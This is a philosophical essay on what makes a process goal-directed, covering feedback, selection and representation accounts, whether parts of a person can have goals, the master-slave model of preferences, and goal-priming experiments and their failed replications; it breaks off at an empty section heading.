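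Okasha adds the qualification that if constant light *causes* the benefit, then keeping the light constant also helped the plankton survive, and so can be called a function too. Goal and function clearly differ only if the benefit merely accompanies the light level. He treats safety from predators as a benefit of this kind, but this may not be right. If dim water protects plankton because fish can't see them in it, then staying in dim water is part of how they stay safe. The plankton would then be a less clear example than either philosopher supposes, though they would still illustrate the difference between what steers a behaviour now and what explains why animals have it.

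The same difference matters for human intentions. According to Trakakis's review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan gives a person's intention not to blink the same status as the purpose of the blink reflex, because both originate in some form of selection. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* replies that the intention is purposeful as an immediate cause of what the person does, whereas the neural machinery behind it is purposeful because of why it evolved. This seems right, at least to the extent that someone who asks what a patient is trying to do at the optician's isn't asking about her evolutionary history.

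### Programs

In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), the biologist Ernst Mayr tried to connect the history of a behaviour with its present cause. He holds that a process is goal-directed if it owes its direction to a *program*, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards an end. The program contains a blueprint of the end and instructions for using that blueprint. Natural selection shaped the program, which is material and exists before the process starts. So a salmon's future arrival upstream doesn't have to cause its journey there.

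Some programs are *closed*, with all their instructions in the genes, while others are *open* and filled in by experience. A gosling's program provides for following a parent, but what the gosling sees early in life determines which object it follows. Mayr also allows programs in the nervous system. When a turkey displays to a hen, a program in his brain controls his movements, and his DNA acts only indirectly, through having helped build that program.

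Mayr thinks the mechanism that starts a process makes it goal-directed, and feedback makes it more precise. On this view a falling stone has an end point but no goal, and presumably neither does the marble. Mayr counts the blink reflex as goal-directed because the eyelid's program is to close when something threatens the eye, but he thinks the knee jerk is probably just an irrelevant property of certain nerves.

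Nagel objected that the knee jerk is programmed too, so a program can't be enough for a goal. Mayr excludes the knee jerk because it has no adaptive role, which suggests that his account relies heavily on selection. Nagel also complained that we can't observe these programs and must be using something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha rightly answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. But Mayr says that we infer the program from the behaviour, so the program offers little help when we don't already know what the behaviour is aimed at.

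Okasha himself objects that genes don't work like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside them, and there is no good reason to treat the genes as the instructions and everything else as circumstances. He suggests keeping the idea that something inside the system specifies its goal, but replacing the program with a representation.

### Representing the end

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield thought that our core concept of having a goal is that of wanting something, and that we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state enough like a want. This explains why people talk easily about the goals of animals and machines, but it leaves open how similar the inner state has to be. Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole turning into a frog, which he took to be goal-directed even though he thought nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles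 a desire for adulthood.

Castelfranchi's division between functions, triggered expectations and true goals gives a more definite answer, because it depends on the role the representation plays. It applies well beyond driving. For example, a man with social anxiety might turn down a party invitation. (Castelfranchi mentions this kind of avoidance, but the details here are invented.) His refusal may have effects that keep his habit of avoidance going although nothing in him represents them, and these would be mere *functions* of his behaviour.

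Alternatively, the invitation may trigger both the refusal and an expectation of relief. If the relief comes, the man will be more likely to refuse next time, even if he didn't refuse in order to get it.

When a person has a true goal, the process starts from the end he wants. Suppose he wants to finish a book by morning and has eighty pages left. If someone invites him to a party, he might refuse, or he might go for an hour and read afterwards. He would have the goal even if nobody had invited him.

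Castelfranchi thinks that psychologists often confuse these cases by treating any behaviour with an obvious point as the result of a conscious or unconscious intention. Most people treat others fairly because they want to be fair. This also spares them guilt, which may reinforce their conduct, but avoiding guilt isn't usually their aim. So even when a result rewards a behaviour, the person may not have been unconsciously pursuing it. A better test is whether the behaviour changes when the result loses its value, which is one of the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action.

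Many animals may have representations that don't fit neatly into this scheme. Millikan's example is the dance with which a honeybee shows other bees where nectar is. The dance is a single signal that both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to it. Millikan would call a signal of this kind inside an animal a primitive thought, though perhaps not a conscious one. A cell in a frog's optic nerve that fires when a fly passes might be a very simple case. Millikan thinks that neither "there's a fly" nor "snap here" accurately translates the firing, because the frog has no way of representing that there *isn't* a fly. Trakakis reports that, in Millikan's view, animals with only such signals also don't represent their goals in a form that would let them know when they had reached them.

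The representation account handles the salmon well, since a state can represent a stream that no longer exists. It also explains why people who give up easily still had goals. It does much less well with the examples that made the feedback account attractive. The blood could stay at 90% water simply because, at that level, the kidneys remove water as fast as the muscles release it, without anything representing that figure. Some philosophers find representations in the tadpole's genes, but Okasha notes that this is more controversial than finding them in a brain. The alternative is to say that neither process has a goal, which conflicts with the views of both Nagel and Mayr.

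### A thermostat beside a lamp

A badly placed thermostat shows how the accounts differ. Somebody sets it to 20 degrees, but a lamp beside its sensor keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. When the heater has warmed the room to 15, the sensor reaches 20 and the heater goes off. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 13, the sensor falls to 18 and the heater starts again. As long as the lamp is on, the thermostat holds the sensor at 20 and the room at 15.

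When a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat's goal on the feedback account can't be a room at 20 degrees, since the system keeps moving the room away from that temperature. While the lamp stays on, the thermostat's behaviour is equally plastic and persistent with respect to a sensor at 20 and a room at 15. If we switch off the lamp, the sensor cools, the heater comes on, and the room warms up to 20. The sensor ends up at 20 whether the lamp is on or off, so a sensor at 20 is the best candidate for the goal. Bedau mentions the more general problem that a faulty system will be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

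On the selection account, the state is wrong because the thermostat is *for* something else. Manufacturers keep making thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms at the temperatures people chose. With the dial at 20, this one has the derived function of bringing the room to 20, and it is failing by 5 degrees. Millikan's definition of function covers artefacts, so she can say this literally. Mayr came to regard artefacts as only analogous to goal-directed organisms, and Searle would say that only the people in the house have a goal. The function is also a derived purpose, since the thermostat is for heating the room only because somebody wants the room warm.

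The representation account is the hardest to get a single answer from. The setting on a thermostat's dial seems to stand for a temperature. The thermostat compares this setting with the state of its sensor and turns on the heater if the two don't match. This is very close to Castelfranchi's description of a true goal, since he allows a mismatch either to start a search for an action or simply to activate one. So either a thermostat has a goal, or representing an end takes more than having a setting that the system compares with something.

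Even if the setting is a representation, it isn't clear whether it represents a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees. If the setting's job helps determine what it represents, it represents the room, and the thermostat misrepresents how warm the room is. If the setting represents whatever the device actually holds constant, it represents the sensor. Appealing to representation therefore doesn't settle the dispute between feedback and selection, because the same dispute arises over what the representation is about.

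The thermostat still differs from a person who wants the room to be at 20 degrees. The person could feel cold, look at another thermometer and move the lamp. Nothing in the thermostat can register a room at 15 as a failure. The driver's braking may be more like the thermostat in this respect. If new glasses made the stop line look a metre closer than it is, she would stop a metre short. Her braking might repeat this error indefinitely, because the distance it relies on would look right. But she could look out of the side window, see the gap and allow for it next time.

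### Do we read goals into nature?

After comparing these accounts, Okasha doubts that they all describe a single phenomenon. Biologists and philosophers have applied the term "goal-directed" to the growth of an embryo, the healing of a wound, the migration of a salmon, the writing of an article and the running of an engine. Each reliably reaches some end despite disturbances. But we can learn how a salmon finds its stream without learning anything about how a salamander regrows a leg.

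He concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if the processes that have it share something in their inner workings. The best candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps bring the process about. This representation need not be conscious, and it could belong to a part of the organism. If there is no such common feature, or if it picks out the wrong processes, goal-directed processes don't form a natural kind.

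Okasha's alternative is that we project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. We may group an embryo with a mating firefly only because each seems to us to behave as if it, or its designer, had a conscious goal. Okasha also notes that biologists seldom use the term "goal-directedness". A search found 14,105 articles from 1900 to 2021 that mentioned it, and only 198 of them were in biology journals.

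That count is weak evidence, because a biologist can attribute a goal without using the word. The psychological bias is better evidence, but it only explains why we might be too ready to see goals. We have to investigate the mechanism to find out whether we are wrong in a given case. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which look over the ground as if planning a route, then make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments have shown that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which determines which way it turns at each moment. Anyone who credited the spider with a plan was projecting. We know this only because researchers discovered the mechanism, and the same kind of research could show that another animal does plan. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do have goals in this sense.

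Bedau considers the view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state, and objects that undiscovered forms of life would then have no goals. Caring about where the marble ends up also doesn't give the marble a goal. These objections don't affect Okasha's suggestion, because it is about why we group certain processes together, and an undiscovered animal could still represent where it was going.

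Goals may well be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Millikan mentions jade and allows that functions might have turned out to be similarly mixed, though she thinks they didn't. The word "goal" may cover both correcting errors and representing an end, which are both real and don't depend on how things strike us. Goals would then be neither a single natural kind nor a projection. The driver's braking might have a goal in the sense in which a target-seeking torpedo has one, but not in the sense in which the driver wants to get to work.

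## Whether a goal found in a part belongs to the part or to the person

Suppose the process that works the driver's brake pedal does have a goal, at least in the way a torpedo has one. The process is only a part of her, so the goal may not be hers. People's kidneys and immune systems do many things that nobody would say those people are trying to do. But the goal could also be entirely hers, and the process just her means of achieving it. Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of the personal and the subpersonal, a distinction that Dennett used in two quite different ways.

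### From a prohibition to a recipe

Dennett's original example, in 1969, was pain. Suppose someone touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away. Dennett thought that once we have said she was in pain, knew where it hurt and moved her hand because of it, we have said all we can in those terms. We can go on to describe her nerves, but then we are no longer talking about pain, because nerves don't feel pain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, takes Dennett to have thought the same about wants. On this reading, the distinction rules out saying that the driver's motor system wants to stop, even when the driver does.

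By 1978, Dennett was recommending a method that the prohibition seems to rule out. The method, which Dennett (2008) quotes in *Competition in the brain*, starts with a task described in mental terms, such as understanding questions in English. A programmer divides the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember, oversee and so on. These are *homunculi*, or little people in the head. The programmer then divides each into "less clever homunculi", and continues until the smallest do something so simple, such as picking the larger of two numbers, that a machine could replace them.

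The homunculi have to get less clever because otherwise they explain nothing. If the driver can decide only because something inside her decides equally well, we still need to know how that thing decides. *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012) credits the psychologist Attneave with noticing in 1961 that a team of specialists, each less able than the whole person, avoids this regress.

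### Catching a ball

Searle said that his dog catches tennis balls without unconsciously doing the mathematics of their flight. Dennett's recipe lets us agree with Searle about the mathematics and still explain the catch.

When a fielder runs to catch a high ball, we can divide her task among a watcher that keeps her eyes on the ball, a runner that gets her to where it will come down, and a grasper that closes her hand in time. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a fielder could reach the ball without knowing where it would land, so the runner need not be as clever as it sounds.

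Say the ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second upwards and 10 forwards. Ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10, it is 10 metres up after one second and again after two, and it lands after three seconds, 30 metres away. Now divide the ball's height by its horizontal distance from the fielder, which gives the tangent of the angle at which she looks up:

- If she stands at 30 metres, where the ball will land, the ratio is 0.5 after one second and 1.0 after two. It rises steadily.
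- If she stands at 25 metres, it is 0.67 and then 2.0. The rise speeds up, and the ball will go over her head.
- If she stands at 35 metres, it is 0.4 and then 0.67. The rise slows down, and the ball will drop in front of her.

The ratio at the landing point after *t* seconds is *gt*/2*v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *v* is the ball's forward speed, so it grows at a constant rate. The runner therefore only has to move her back when the ratio's rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. We can divide the runner in turn into a gauge that measures how fast the ratio is rising, a store that holds the previous measurement, a comparer that picks the larger of the two, and a switch that sends her legs backward or forward. The comparer is the kind of functionary that Dennett thought a machine could replace.

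This breakdown starts with a fielder who wants to catch a ball. The runner, one level down, seems to want to get under it. The parts at the next level are a gauge, a store, a comparer and a switch. None of them wants anything, and none represents the place where the ball will land. Saying that the runner wants to get under the ball is a convenient summary of what these parts achieve together. It is harder to treat the fielder's wish to catch the ball as a summary of this kind, because she would stop running if the umpire called the ball dead, while the runner's rule would still apply.

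Still, we can't tell from the breakdown at which step goals stop. A more complicated runner might store a representation of the landing place and choose between routes to it. We could use the recipe to divide that runner into mindless parts, just as we can divide the fielder.

### Can only whole people want things?

The recipe assumes that it makes sense to describe a part of someone as wanting or deciding. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny this. They say that describing brains this way commits the *mereological fallacy* of attributing to a part what only the whole can have. In *The Mereological Fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2026) apply the point to wanting and say that the human being, not the brain, wants and decides. According to a review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, its authors Bennett and Hacker think that claims about what brains want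 are senseless, not false, so no experiment could support or refute them.

This objection is about what words mean, so it is separate from the worry about regress, which is about what an explanation achieves. A clock keeps time, for example, although no single wheel in it does. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* gives the example of water, which is wet although its atoms are not.

Bennett and Hacker rely on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. Drayson notes that this leaves open whether parts of the brain behave enough like a human being to qualify. Dennett replied that, surprisingly, parts of our brains do behave in ways strikingly like guessing and deciding, and he thought this likeness justified stretching the ordinary words. In his view, the parts have a diluted, "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo"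 version of what people have.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, rejects both the objection that it is a mistake to ascribe a person's psychological capacities to parts and the compromise of ascribing only weaker versions of them. Parts often share capacities with wholes. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do, and planets rotate as do the nuclei of their atoms, which nobody describes as only quasi-rotating. Figdor thinks we can apply "rotate" at every scale because we know rotation from spinning tops and ballerinas, and because equations define what counts as rotating. She argues that psychology is acquiring such equations. For instance, Sutton and Barto's 1981 model of learning describes a system that predicts rewards. They based it on data from animals but suggested that it might also fit groups of neurons, and two decades later Suri and Schultz used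 it to simulate the activity of real neurons.

Figdor's examples make it hard to believe that grammar alone settles whether a part can predict or remember. They are less convincing about wanting, because everybody agrees on what it takes to rotate, but no equation is accepted as settling what it takes to have a goal. If correcting errors is enough, then many parts of a person have goals in the full sense, and Dennett's prefixes are unnecessary. If a goal must be something the person can weigh against her other aims, then few parts have any, though not because they are parts.

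### What the two levels are levels of

Hornsby thinks Dennett was right the first time. She defends the prohibition with an argument about Descartes, who held that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the middle of the brain. When someone raises her hand, her soul must be trying to move the hand, because it doesn't try to move the gland, just as ordinary people don't try to move their nerves. But the soul is some distance from the hand. Either it moves the hand directly, as if by magic, or it moves the hand through something else and would have to know how that thing affects hands, which it doesn't. Hornsby says a piece of brain is in the same position. We can make sense of the movement only by starting with a person, who can simply raise her hand when she wants to.

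A thermostat, though, warms a room by closing a circuit, without knowing how heaters work. Hornsby could reply that a thermostat isn't trying to do anything in the sense in which a person is. That seems true, but then the argument shows only that we shouldn't expect to find a person's kind of trying inside one of her parts. A part might still have a simpler kind of goal.

Hornsby thinks a part of a person has goals only in an "as if" sense. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it believes nothing. She accepts that psychologists can usefully describe subsystems in this way when they ask *how* people are able to see, move or calculate. But in her view, such descriptions can't explain *why* someone did something. We know why a woman got on a bus if we know that she thought it went to Westminster, and details about her brain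 don't improve on that answer.

Drayson separates the two questions in a similar way, but she thinks both kinds of answer can use mental terms. A personal explanation is *horizontal*, which means it explains an event by what came before it. For example, the driver stopped because she saw the red light and wanted to obey it. A subpersonal explanation is *vertical*, which means it explains an ability by the abilities of the parts. The driver can stop at the line because one system estimates the distance and another adjusts the pressure of her foot.

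If this is right, we can't tell whether a goal belongs to the person or to a part from the kind of explanation it appears in. On some theories, the driver's desire to stop is a state of one of her subsystems, so both explanations refer to the same thing. Drayson also warns against equating the subpersonal with the unconscious. She thinks many writers who talk of "subpersonal states" really mean what the philosopher Stephen Stich called *subdoxastic* states, which carry information that the person can't use in reasoning or speech. Whether the person can use the information is a more helpful test for our purposes. The driver can't use the exact force her foot will apply in her reasoning, but she can easily use the fact that she is stopping.

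The disagreement is partly about what Dennett meant. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) calls his acceptance of homunculi a radical change of mind, but argues that he could have kept the same distinction throughout if the prohibition was never part of its definition. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a paper for a 2026 conference, finds three different views in the 1969 book alone. Dennett kept the personal and subpersonal levels apart when he discussed pain. He proposed replacing the everyday word "awareness" with two new terms, defined partly by facts about the brain's speech mechanisms. He connected the levels in his account of reasons, where something is my real reason for acting because an event with that content is among the causes of what I do.

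The driver's braking fits several goals, including avoiding a fine. If Dennett was right about reasons, she braked to avoid a fine only if a brain event about a fine helped cause her to brake. A fact about her parts would then determine what the goal was, but the goal would still be hers.

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, would drop the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels. He lists supposed marks of the personal level, such as that its states are conscious, have a first-person perspective, and belong to the whole organism or to the person as such. Some defenders of the personal level accept that personal states can be unconscious, so even they don't treat the list as a definition. His main objection is that scientists don't need the distinction to model intelligent behaviour. Their models include memories, beliefs and low-level processing as causes that work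 side by side. Differences among these causes don't establish a separate personal level, just as the differences between solids and gases don't establish a gaseous level of nature.

Rupert denies only that desires occupy a special level that we can study without science, not that people have them. If we accept this, it still makes sense to ask whose goal something is, but the answer may be a matter of degree. If the driver changed her mind about obeying traffic lights, some of the causes of her stop would change and others would stay the same.

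### Who guides the movement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached the question of ownership by distinguishing movements a person guides from movements guided by a mechanism inside her. When the light fades, her pupils widen. This movement has a purpose, and something controls it, since the pupils will narrow again if the light returns. But the mechanism controls it, and she doesn't guide it herself as she guides her hand when she turns on a lamp.

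A person can guide something without constantly adjusting it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. By this standard, the driver who brakes without noticing probably guides the stop, as long as she would intervene if something went wrong. She would not be guiding it if she were so lost in thought that only a crash would get her attention.

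Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, points out that goal representations alone can't make guidance the person's own, because some of them, such as those for the bend of each finger, belong only to the motor system. An account of action therefore has to say when a state belongs to the whole individual, and it should also work for animals that don't reflect on their reasons.

Buehler's proposal comes from research on visual attention. A macaque looking for raspberries moves his attention from one part of a bush to the next. If a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of his view, it captures his attention whether he likes it or not. Psychologists attribute the capture to a system that responds to conspicuous things and that intentions often can't influence. According to Buehler, the search is different because it is controlled by the *central executive*, the system that switches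 between tasks, keeps relevant information in memory, and suppresses distractions and habitual responses. He suggests that an individual's guidance consists in such control, at least in primates, and that some other central structure may play the same role in a spider.

He offers this to deepen our idea of guidance, not to define it, and the example of the driver shows why a definition would be difficult. Practice reduces the executive control that braking needs. The driver guides the stop if it is enough that her executive system would suppress the movement when a police officer waved her on, but not if the system must be actively directing her foot.

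The executive system is also only one system inside the person. Buehler doesn't identify it with a particular brain region, but it seems fair to ask why its control should count as the person's when the motor system's doesn't. Presumably it counts because the executive system combines what the other systems supply, so its decisions reflect more of what the person knows and wants. This is plausible, but it assumes that the executive system serves the person as a whole.

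### When the conscious part is the servant

Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, imagines a mind in which that assumption is false. It has an unconscious part, the "master", whose lasting goals are health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part, the "slave", which controls everything the agent says and does. The unconscious part can't act, but it can influence the conscious part by rewarding and punishing it with pleasure and pain, and by changing what it cares about.

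Suppose mathematics would be a good route to status, so the unconscious part makes the conscious part obsessed with number theory. The conscious part now says sincerely that it loves numbers for their own sake. Years later, politics looks like a better route to status, and the mathematician suddenly comes to see abstract mathematics as a waste of time. Similarly, a politician may sincerely want power only to help others, then lose interest in helping them once the power is secure.

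Here the lasting goals are unconscious and the conscious ones are temporary means to them, which reverses the usual assumption that subconscious processes merely serve the person's goals. Wei Dai observes that any subroutine, viewed in isolation, seems to pursue its assigned task as an end in itself. We don't usually count such tasks among the real preferences of the mind that contains the subroutine, so why should we treat the conscious part differently?

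Wei Dai designed the model as a thought experiment to test proposals for working out what people really want. It isn't evidence that minds work like this, and the discussion below the post contains some good reasons to doubt it. One commenter argues that torture wouldn't hurt if an unconscious part could withhold pain whenever pain didn't serve its goals, and that too many people devote themselves to mathematics for status to explain it. The commenter thinks evolution is the real master, and that odd enthusiasms are misfirings of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. Another complains that the model replaces one little person in the head with two, and so explains neither.

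Wei Dai answers that the master represents unconscious parts of the mind, not natural selection. If a man's ancestors left more children because they sought status, seeking status may be a function of his interest in mathematics without being the goal of anything in him. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson, whose writings inspired the model, similarly distinguishes the evolutionary motives that interest him from the plan that someone has in mind. For the model to describe a hidden *goal*, something in the man would have to keep track of his status and change his interests when they stopped producing it.

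### Does the other side deserve a compromise?

If a mind contained two sets of goals, it wouldn't be obvious which were the person's. Scott Alexander (2009), in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, considers a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. On one theory, he really wants to stop, but something unconscious takes over his actions. On another, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind produces regrets because other people expect them. Alexander thinks these theories describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious determines what he does. The theories differ only in which preference counts as real.

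Alexander sides with the conscious mind, because it can reason, has morals and has experiences. In the discussion that followed, Hanson recommended looking for a compromise between the conflicting parts. Someone also objected that Alexander's evidence for the conscious mind's superiority was the conscious mind's opinion of itself. Alexander replied that one could dismiss any argument this way, including the case for evolution, since all arguments come from conscious minds.

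Hanson's sympathy for the other side fits his view of the conscious mind, which *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, a post on his blog, compares to a company's public relations department. The department tells a noble story about what the company does and occasionally prevents something that would look bad, but profits drive most decisions. Hanson therefore advises people to accept that their motives are less noble than they would like. A commenter whom Hanson addresses as Eliezer answers that a person has chosen his ideals and so has to enforce them, even if other forces in his mind often win.

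It isn't clear what the conscious part would be compromising with. Alexander compares the unconscious to a kidney. He thinks the unconscious can do remarkable things, as a honeybee can, but he sees no sign that it forms opinions, and he says he would think differently about a second personality. One commenter on Wei Dai's model describes a compromise that doesn't require a second personality, in which the conscious part adopts values closer to the unconscious ones so that the conscious values need adjusting less often. The drawback is that people who sincerely believe in their own high motives are better at convincing others.

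Even if Alexander is right to ignore his unconscious, that doesn't show that it has no goals. If only beings with experiences deserve moral consideration, an unconscious process might have goals and still not deserve it.

### What independence would take

Wei Dai's comparison with a subroutine relies on the common inference that an end which serves another end isn't really a goal. The inference fails for people, since a driver who needs petrol only to get to work does want petrol. It also fails when someone else has instilled the end. Parents may encourage a child to love music because they think it will get her into a good university, and she may still love it. The number theorist in the model is like that child. Until the next rewrite, he might well turn down an easier route to status so that he could keep doing mathematics.

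If a part of a person has a goal of its own, and not just a function it performs for the person, it should keep pursuing that goal even when doing so no longer benefits the person.

Dennett came to regret part of his account of the mind, which pictured homunculi as a committee with simple machines at the bottom. In a computer, every circuit gets electricity however well it performs, so no circuit has anything to gain or lose. Dennett came to think that neurons, by contrast, compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that in this sense they "want" something. They still cooperate, unlike cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) think this change of mind reveals a tension in Dennett's work between treating parts as agents and treating them as components with a design. It also complicates the idea that wants fade out as a system is divided into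 simpler parts, since a neuron may have more at stake than the system it belongs to.

But a process can persist when it is unwanted without having a goal. A person's pupils widen in the dark even if a doctor needs them to stay narrow. Alexander complains that his unconscious makes him flee from supposedly haunted houses long after he has concluded that there are no ghosts. He treats this as a sign of stupidity, because the process still pursues a subgoal that no longer helps keep him safe. But an independent goal would also look like this, since the process would keep pursuing an end that no longer served its original purpose. We need to know whether the process is pursuing the end or merely responding to a trigger.

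One way to test whether a part has a goal of its own is to block its usual means. If it has one, it should plan around the obstacle, or at least try something else. A commenter on Wei Dai's model, who regards our unconscious drives as the remains of a dead master, says that they don't plan back when you plan how to fight them. A part with its own goal should also stop once it has what it is after, however that came about. In the discussion of Alexander's post, a commenter with obsessive-compulsive disorder describes writing down the time at which he locked his door. When the urge to check returns, he reads the note and the urge mostly goes away, which suggests that it aims at being sure rather than at checking. Another commenter with the disorder has to touch a red dish on the way out, and doesn't believe that it achieves anything. These are only two people's reports, but they show how similar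 compulsions could differ in whether they serve a goal.

So a part would have to pass two tests to have a goal independent of the person's. It would have to keep pursuing the goal when she no longer benefits, and it would have to vary its means until it achieved that goal. The Selfish Goal model in psychology holds that people's goals sometimes pass the first test. Wei Dai's unconscious part passes the second by design, since it switches from mathematics to politics when the prospects change. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real process passes both.

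A driver's braking routine fails one test for having a goal of its own, because it doesn't switch to another method when the first one fails. Many people who drive find their right foot pressing the floor when they are passengers and the person at the wheel brakes late. The routine starts whether or not pressing will help, and when the car doesn't slow, it produces no other action. If the passenger reaches for the handbrake, she does so because she herself wants the car to stop.

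## Experiments on goals activated without awareness

A braking routine that tries nothing else when the pedal fails probably doesn't have a goal of its own. Social psychologists have described better candidates. In their experiments, reading a few words made people work harder at a task without knowing why, and some kept working after the experimenter had told them to stop. If these results are right, subconscious processes can do more than respond to a trigger. But other laboratories have tried to reproduce some of these results and have mostly failed.

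### Words hidden in a puzzle

*Priming* means exposing someone to one thing in order to change how they respond to the next. In its best-established form, people recognise the word "nurse" faster when they have just seen "doctor", a finding researchers have repeated many times. *Goal priming* extends the idea to motivation. Participants come across words linked to a goal, such as doing well, and then do a seemingly unrelated task.

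In *The Automated Will* (2001), Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues reported five experiments of this kind. In the first, 78 people searched a grid of letters for a list of words. For one group the list included words like "compete", "succeed" and "win", and for the other it included words like "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then got more grids, with a theme but no list, and tried to find as many words as possible. The group that had seen the achievement words found more.

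The two groups' averages differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Psychologists often call this size of difference *d*. At a *d* of 0.7, a randomly chosen person from the achievement group would beat a randomly chosen person from the other group about 69% of the time.

Finding extra words doesn't show that anyone had acquired a goal. William James thought that just having an action in mind tends to produce it, and an earlier experiment of Bargh's seemed to support him. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues) describes how 34 students unscrambled sentences about rudeness, politeness or neither, and then had to find an experimenter, who was busy chatting. Those who had unscrambled the rude sentences were more likely to interrupt. The simpler explanation is that having rudeness in mind affected what they did, though perhaps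 they had a goal of being rude.

Bargh and his colleagues therefore looked for things that goals do and mere associations don't:

- An association should fade, but a goal should get stronger until the person reaches it. When participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the first puzzle and the later ones, the effect of the achievement words more than doubled.
- A goal should make people persist. Participants made words out of letter tiles until a voice on an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that more than half of those who had seen achievement words carried on, compared with about a fifth of the others.
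- People should return to a goal after an interruption. When the experimenters interrupted a word task and then offered a choice between going back to it and rating cartoons, about two thirds of the achievement group went back, compared with about a third of the others.

These tests are well suited to distinguishing a goal from an association, but they can't show whether the goal is unconscious. Someone knowingly absorbed in a word game will also keep playing after the bell and want to finish it later.

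### How an idea could become a want

Reading the word "win" or reading about somebody else's victory brings winning to mind, but we don't start competing every time. Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts suggest in *The Unconscious Will* (2010) that pursuing a goal requires two things. The idea of an outcome must prepare the actions that usually lead to it, and a positive feeling attached to that idea must mark the outcome as worth some effort. Since both can happen outside awareness, they argue, a person can start to pursue something without having decided to.

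In one experiment behind this account, students squeezed a handgrip when a signal appeared on a screen. Beforehand, words about exertion flashed too briefly for them to read. Some students then saw a readable positive word, such as "good". The exertion words alone made students start squeezing sooner, but only those who also saw the positive words squeezed harder.

In Castelfranchi's terms, the exertion words alone look like a trigger, since they sped up a movement without making anyone care about it. Adding value produced extra effort, which is closer to what we expect of a goal. Still, the students had all agreed to squeeze the grip when the signal came, so at most the words affected how they did something they already meant to do.

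*The Addict in Us all* describes related experiments in which Aarts and Custers subliminally paired an activity with positive feeling. Participants then reported wanting to pursue the activity more, and in later studies they behaved accordingly. The article explains this by a kind of desire that grows with past reward and is triggered automatically by reminders of it. If that is right, a want can arise without deliberation, though people can still be aware of it, as these participants were when they reported wanting the activity.

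### Attempts to repeat the results

Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the word-search experiment and the version with a five-minute delay in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013). Bargh no longer had most of the original puzzles, so they made new ones from the published description. Participants drew a sealed puzzle from a box and solved it alone, to keep the experimenter from influencing them.

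In the first experiment, with 98 people, those who had searched for achievement words later found an average of 17.8 words out of 30, and the others found 19.4. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the one predicted (*d* = −0.24). In the second, with a delay and 66 people, the averages were 19.28 and 19.29. If the true effect were as large as the one measured in Bargh's first experiment, the 98-person experiment would have had a 93% chance of detecting it and the 66-person experiment an 80% chance. If the true *d* were only 0.2, both would have had less than a 20% chance. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a large effect but provide little evidence about a small one.

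Harris and her colleagues also suggested how the original result could have arisen without priming. Bargh's team apparently used a single puzzle for each group. If, say, the achievement words ran along the same diagonal as many words in the later grids, that group would have had better practice. The replications used five arrangements for each group. Bargh, who reviewed the paper, suggested instead that his experimenter may have stayed in the room. It is hard to see why that would matter to a goal that was supposed to work automatically, and other researchers have reported priming effects over the internet, with no experimenter present.

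Neither replication attempt covered the experiments on persistence and resumption, whose results look most like the pursuit of a goal. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the work of Harris and colleagues as the only attempt to replicate the 2001 paper. So there is no recorded direct replication of these experiments, successful or failed.

In a second line of work, researchers tried to show that unconscious goals are flexible. *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments* reported that achievement words helped people learn the structure of unfamiliar situations in two quite different tasks, one of which was running an imaginary sugar factory. Many psychologists had assumed that an unconscious goal could only set off actions the person had already learned. If a primed goal can also help people learn, it does much more than the braking routine.

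A large project, published in 2015, repeated experiments from across psychology, including the second of these. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 107)* (2018) compares the results. The original experiment had 93 participants and barely reached statistical significance. In the repetition, which had 158, participants who had seen achievement words did slightly worse than the others, but the difference was not significant. Only 36% of the 97 significant findings that the project retested held up.

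Attempts to prime other goals have done no better. FORRT's *Using implicit goal priming to improve the quality of self-report data* records a failed attempt to prime honesty, first with 150 students and then with adults online. Another attempt concerned satisfaction, since a goal should stop influencing a person once she has reached it. Albarracín and colleagues had reported in 2008 that words about action made people think more about a later task, but only if they had not already had a chance to be active. According to *Many Labs 5*, Sonnleitner and Voracek found no such pattern in 2015, with 105 German participants.

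### What the averages show

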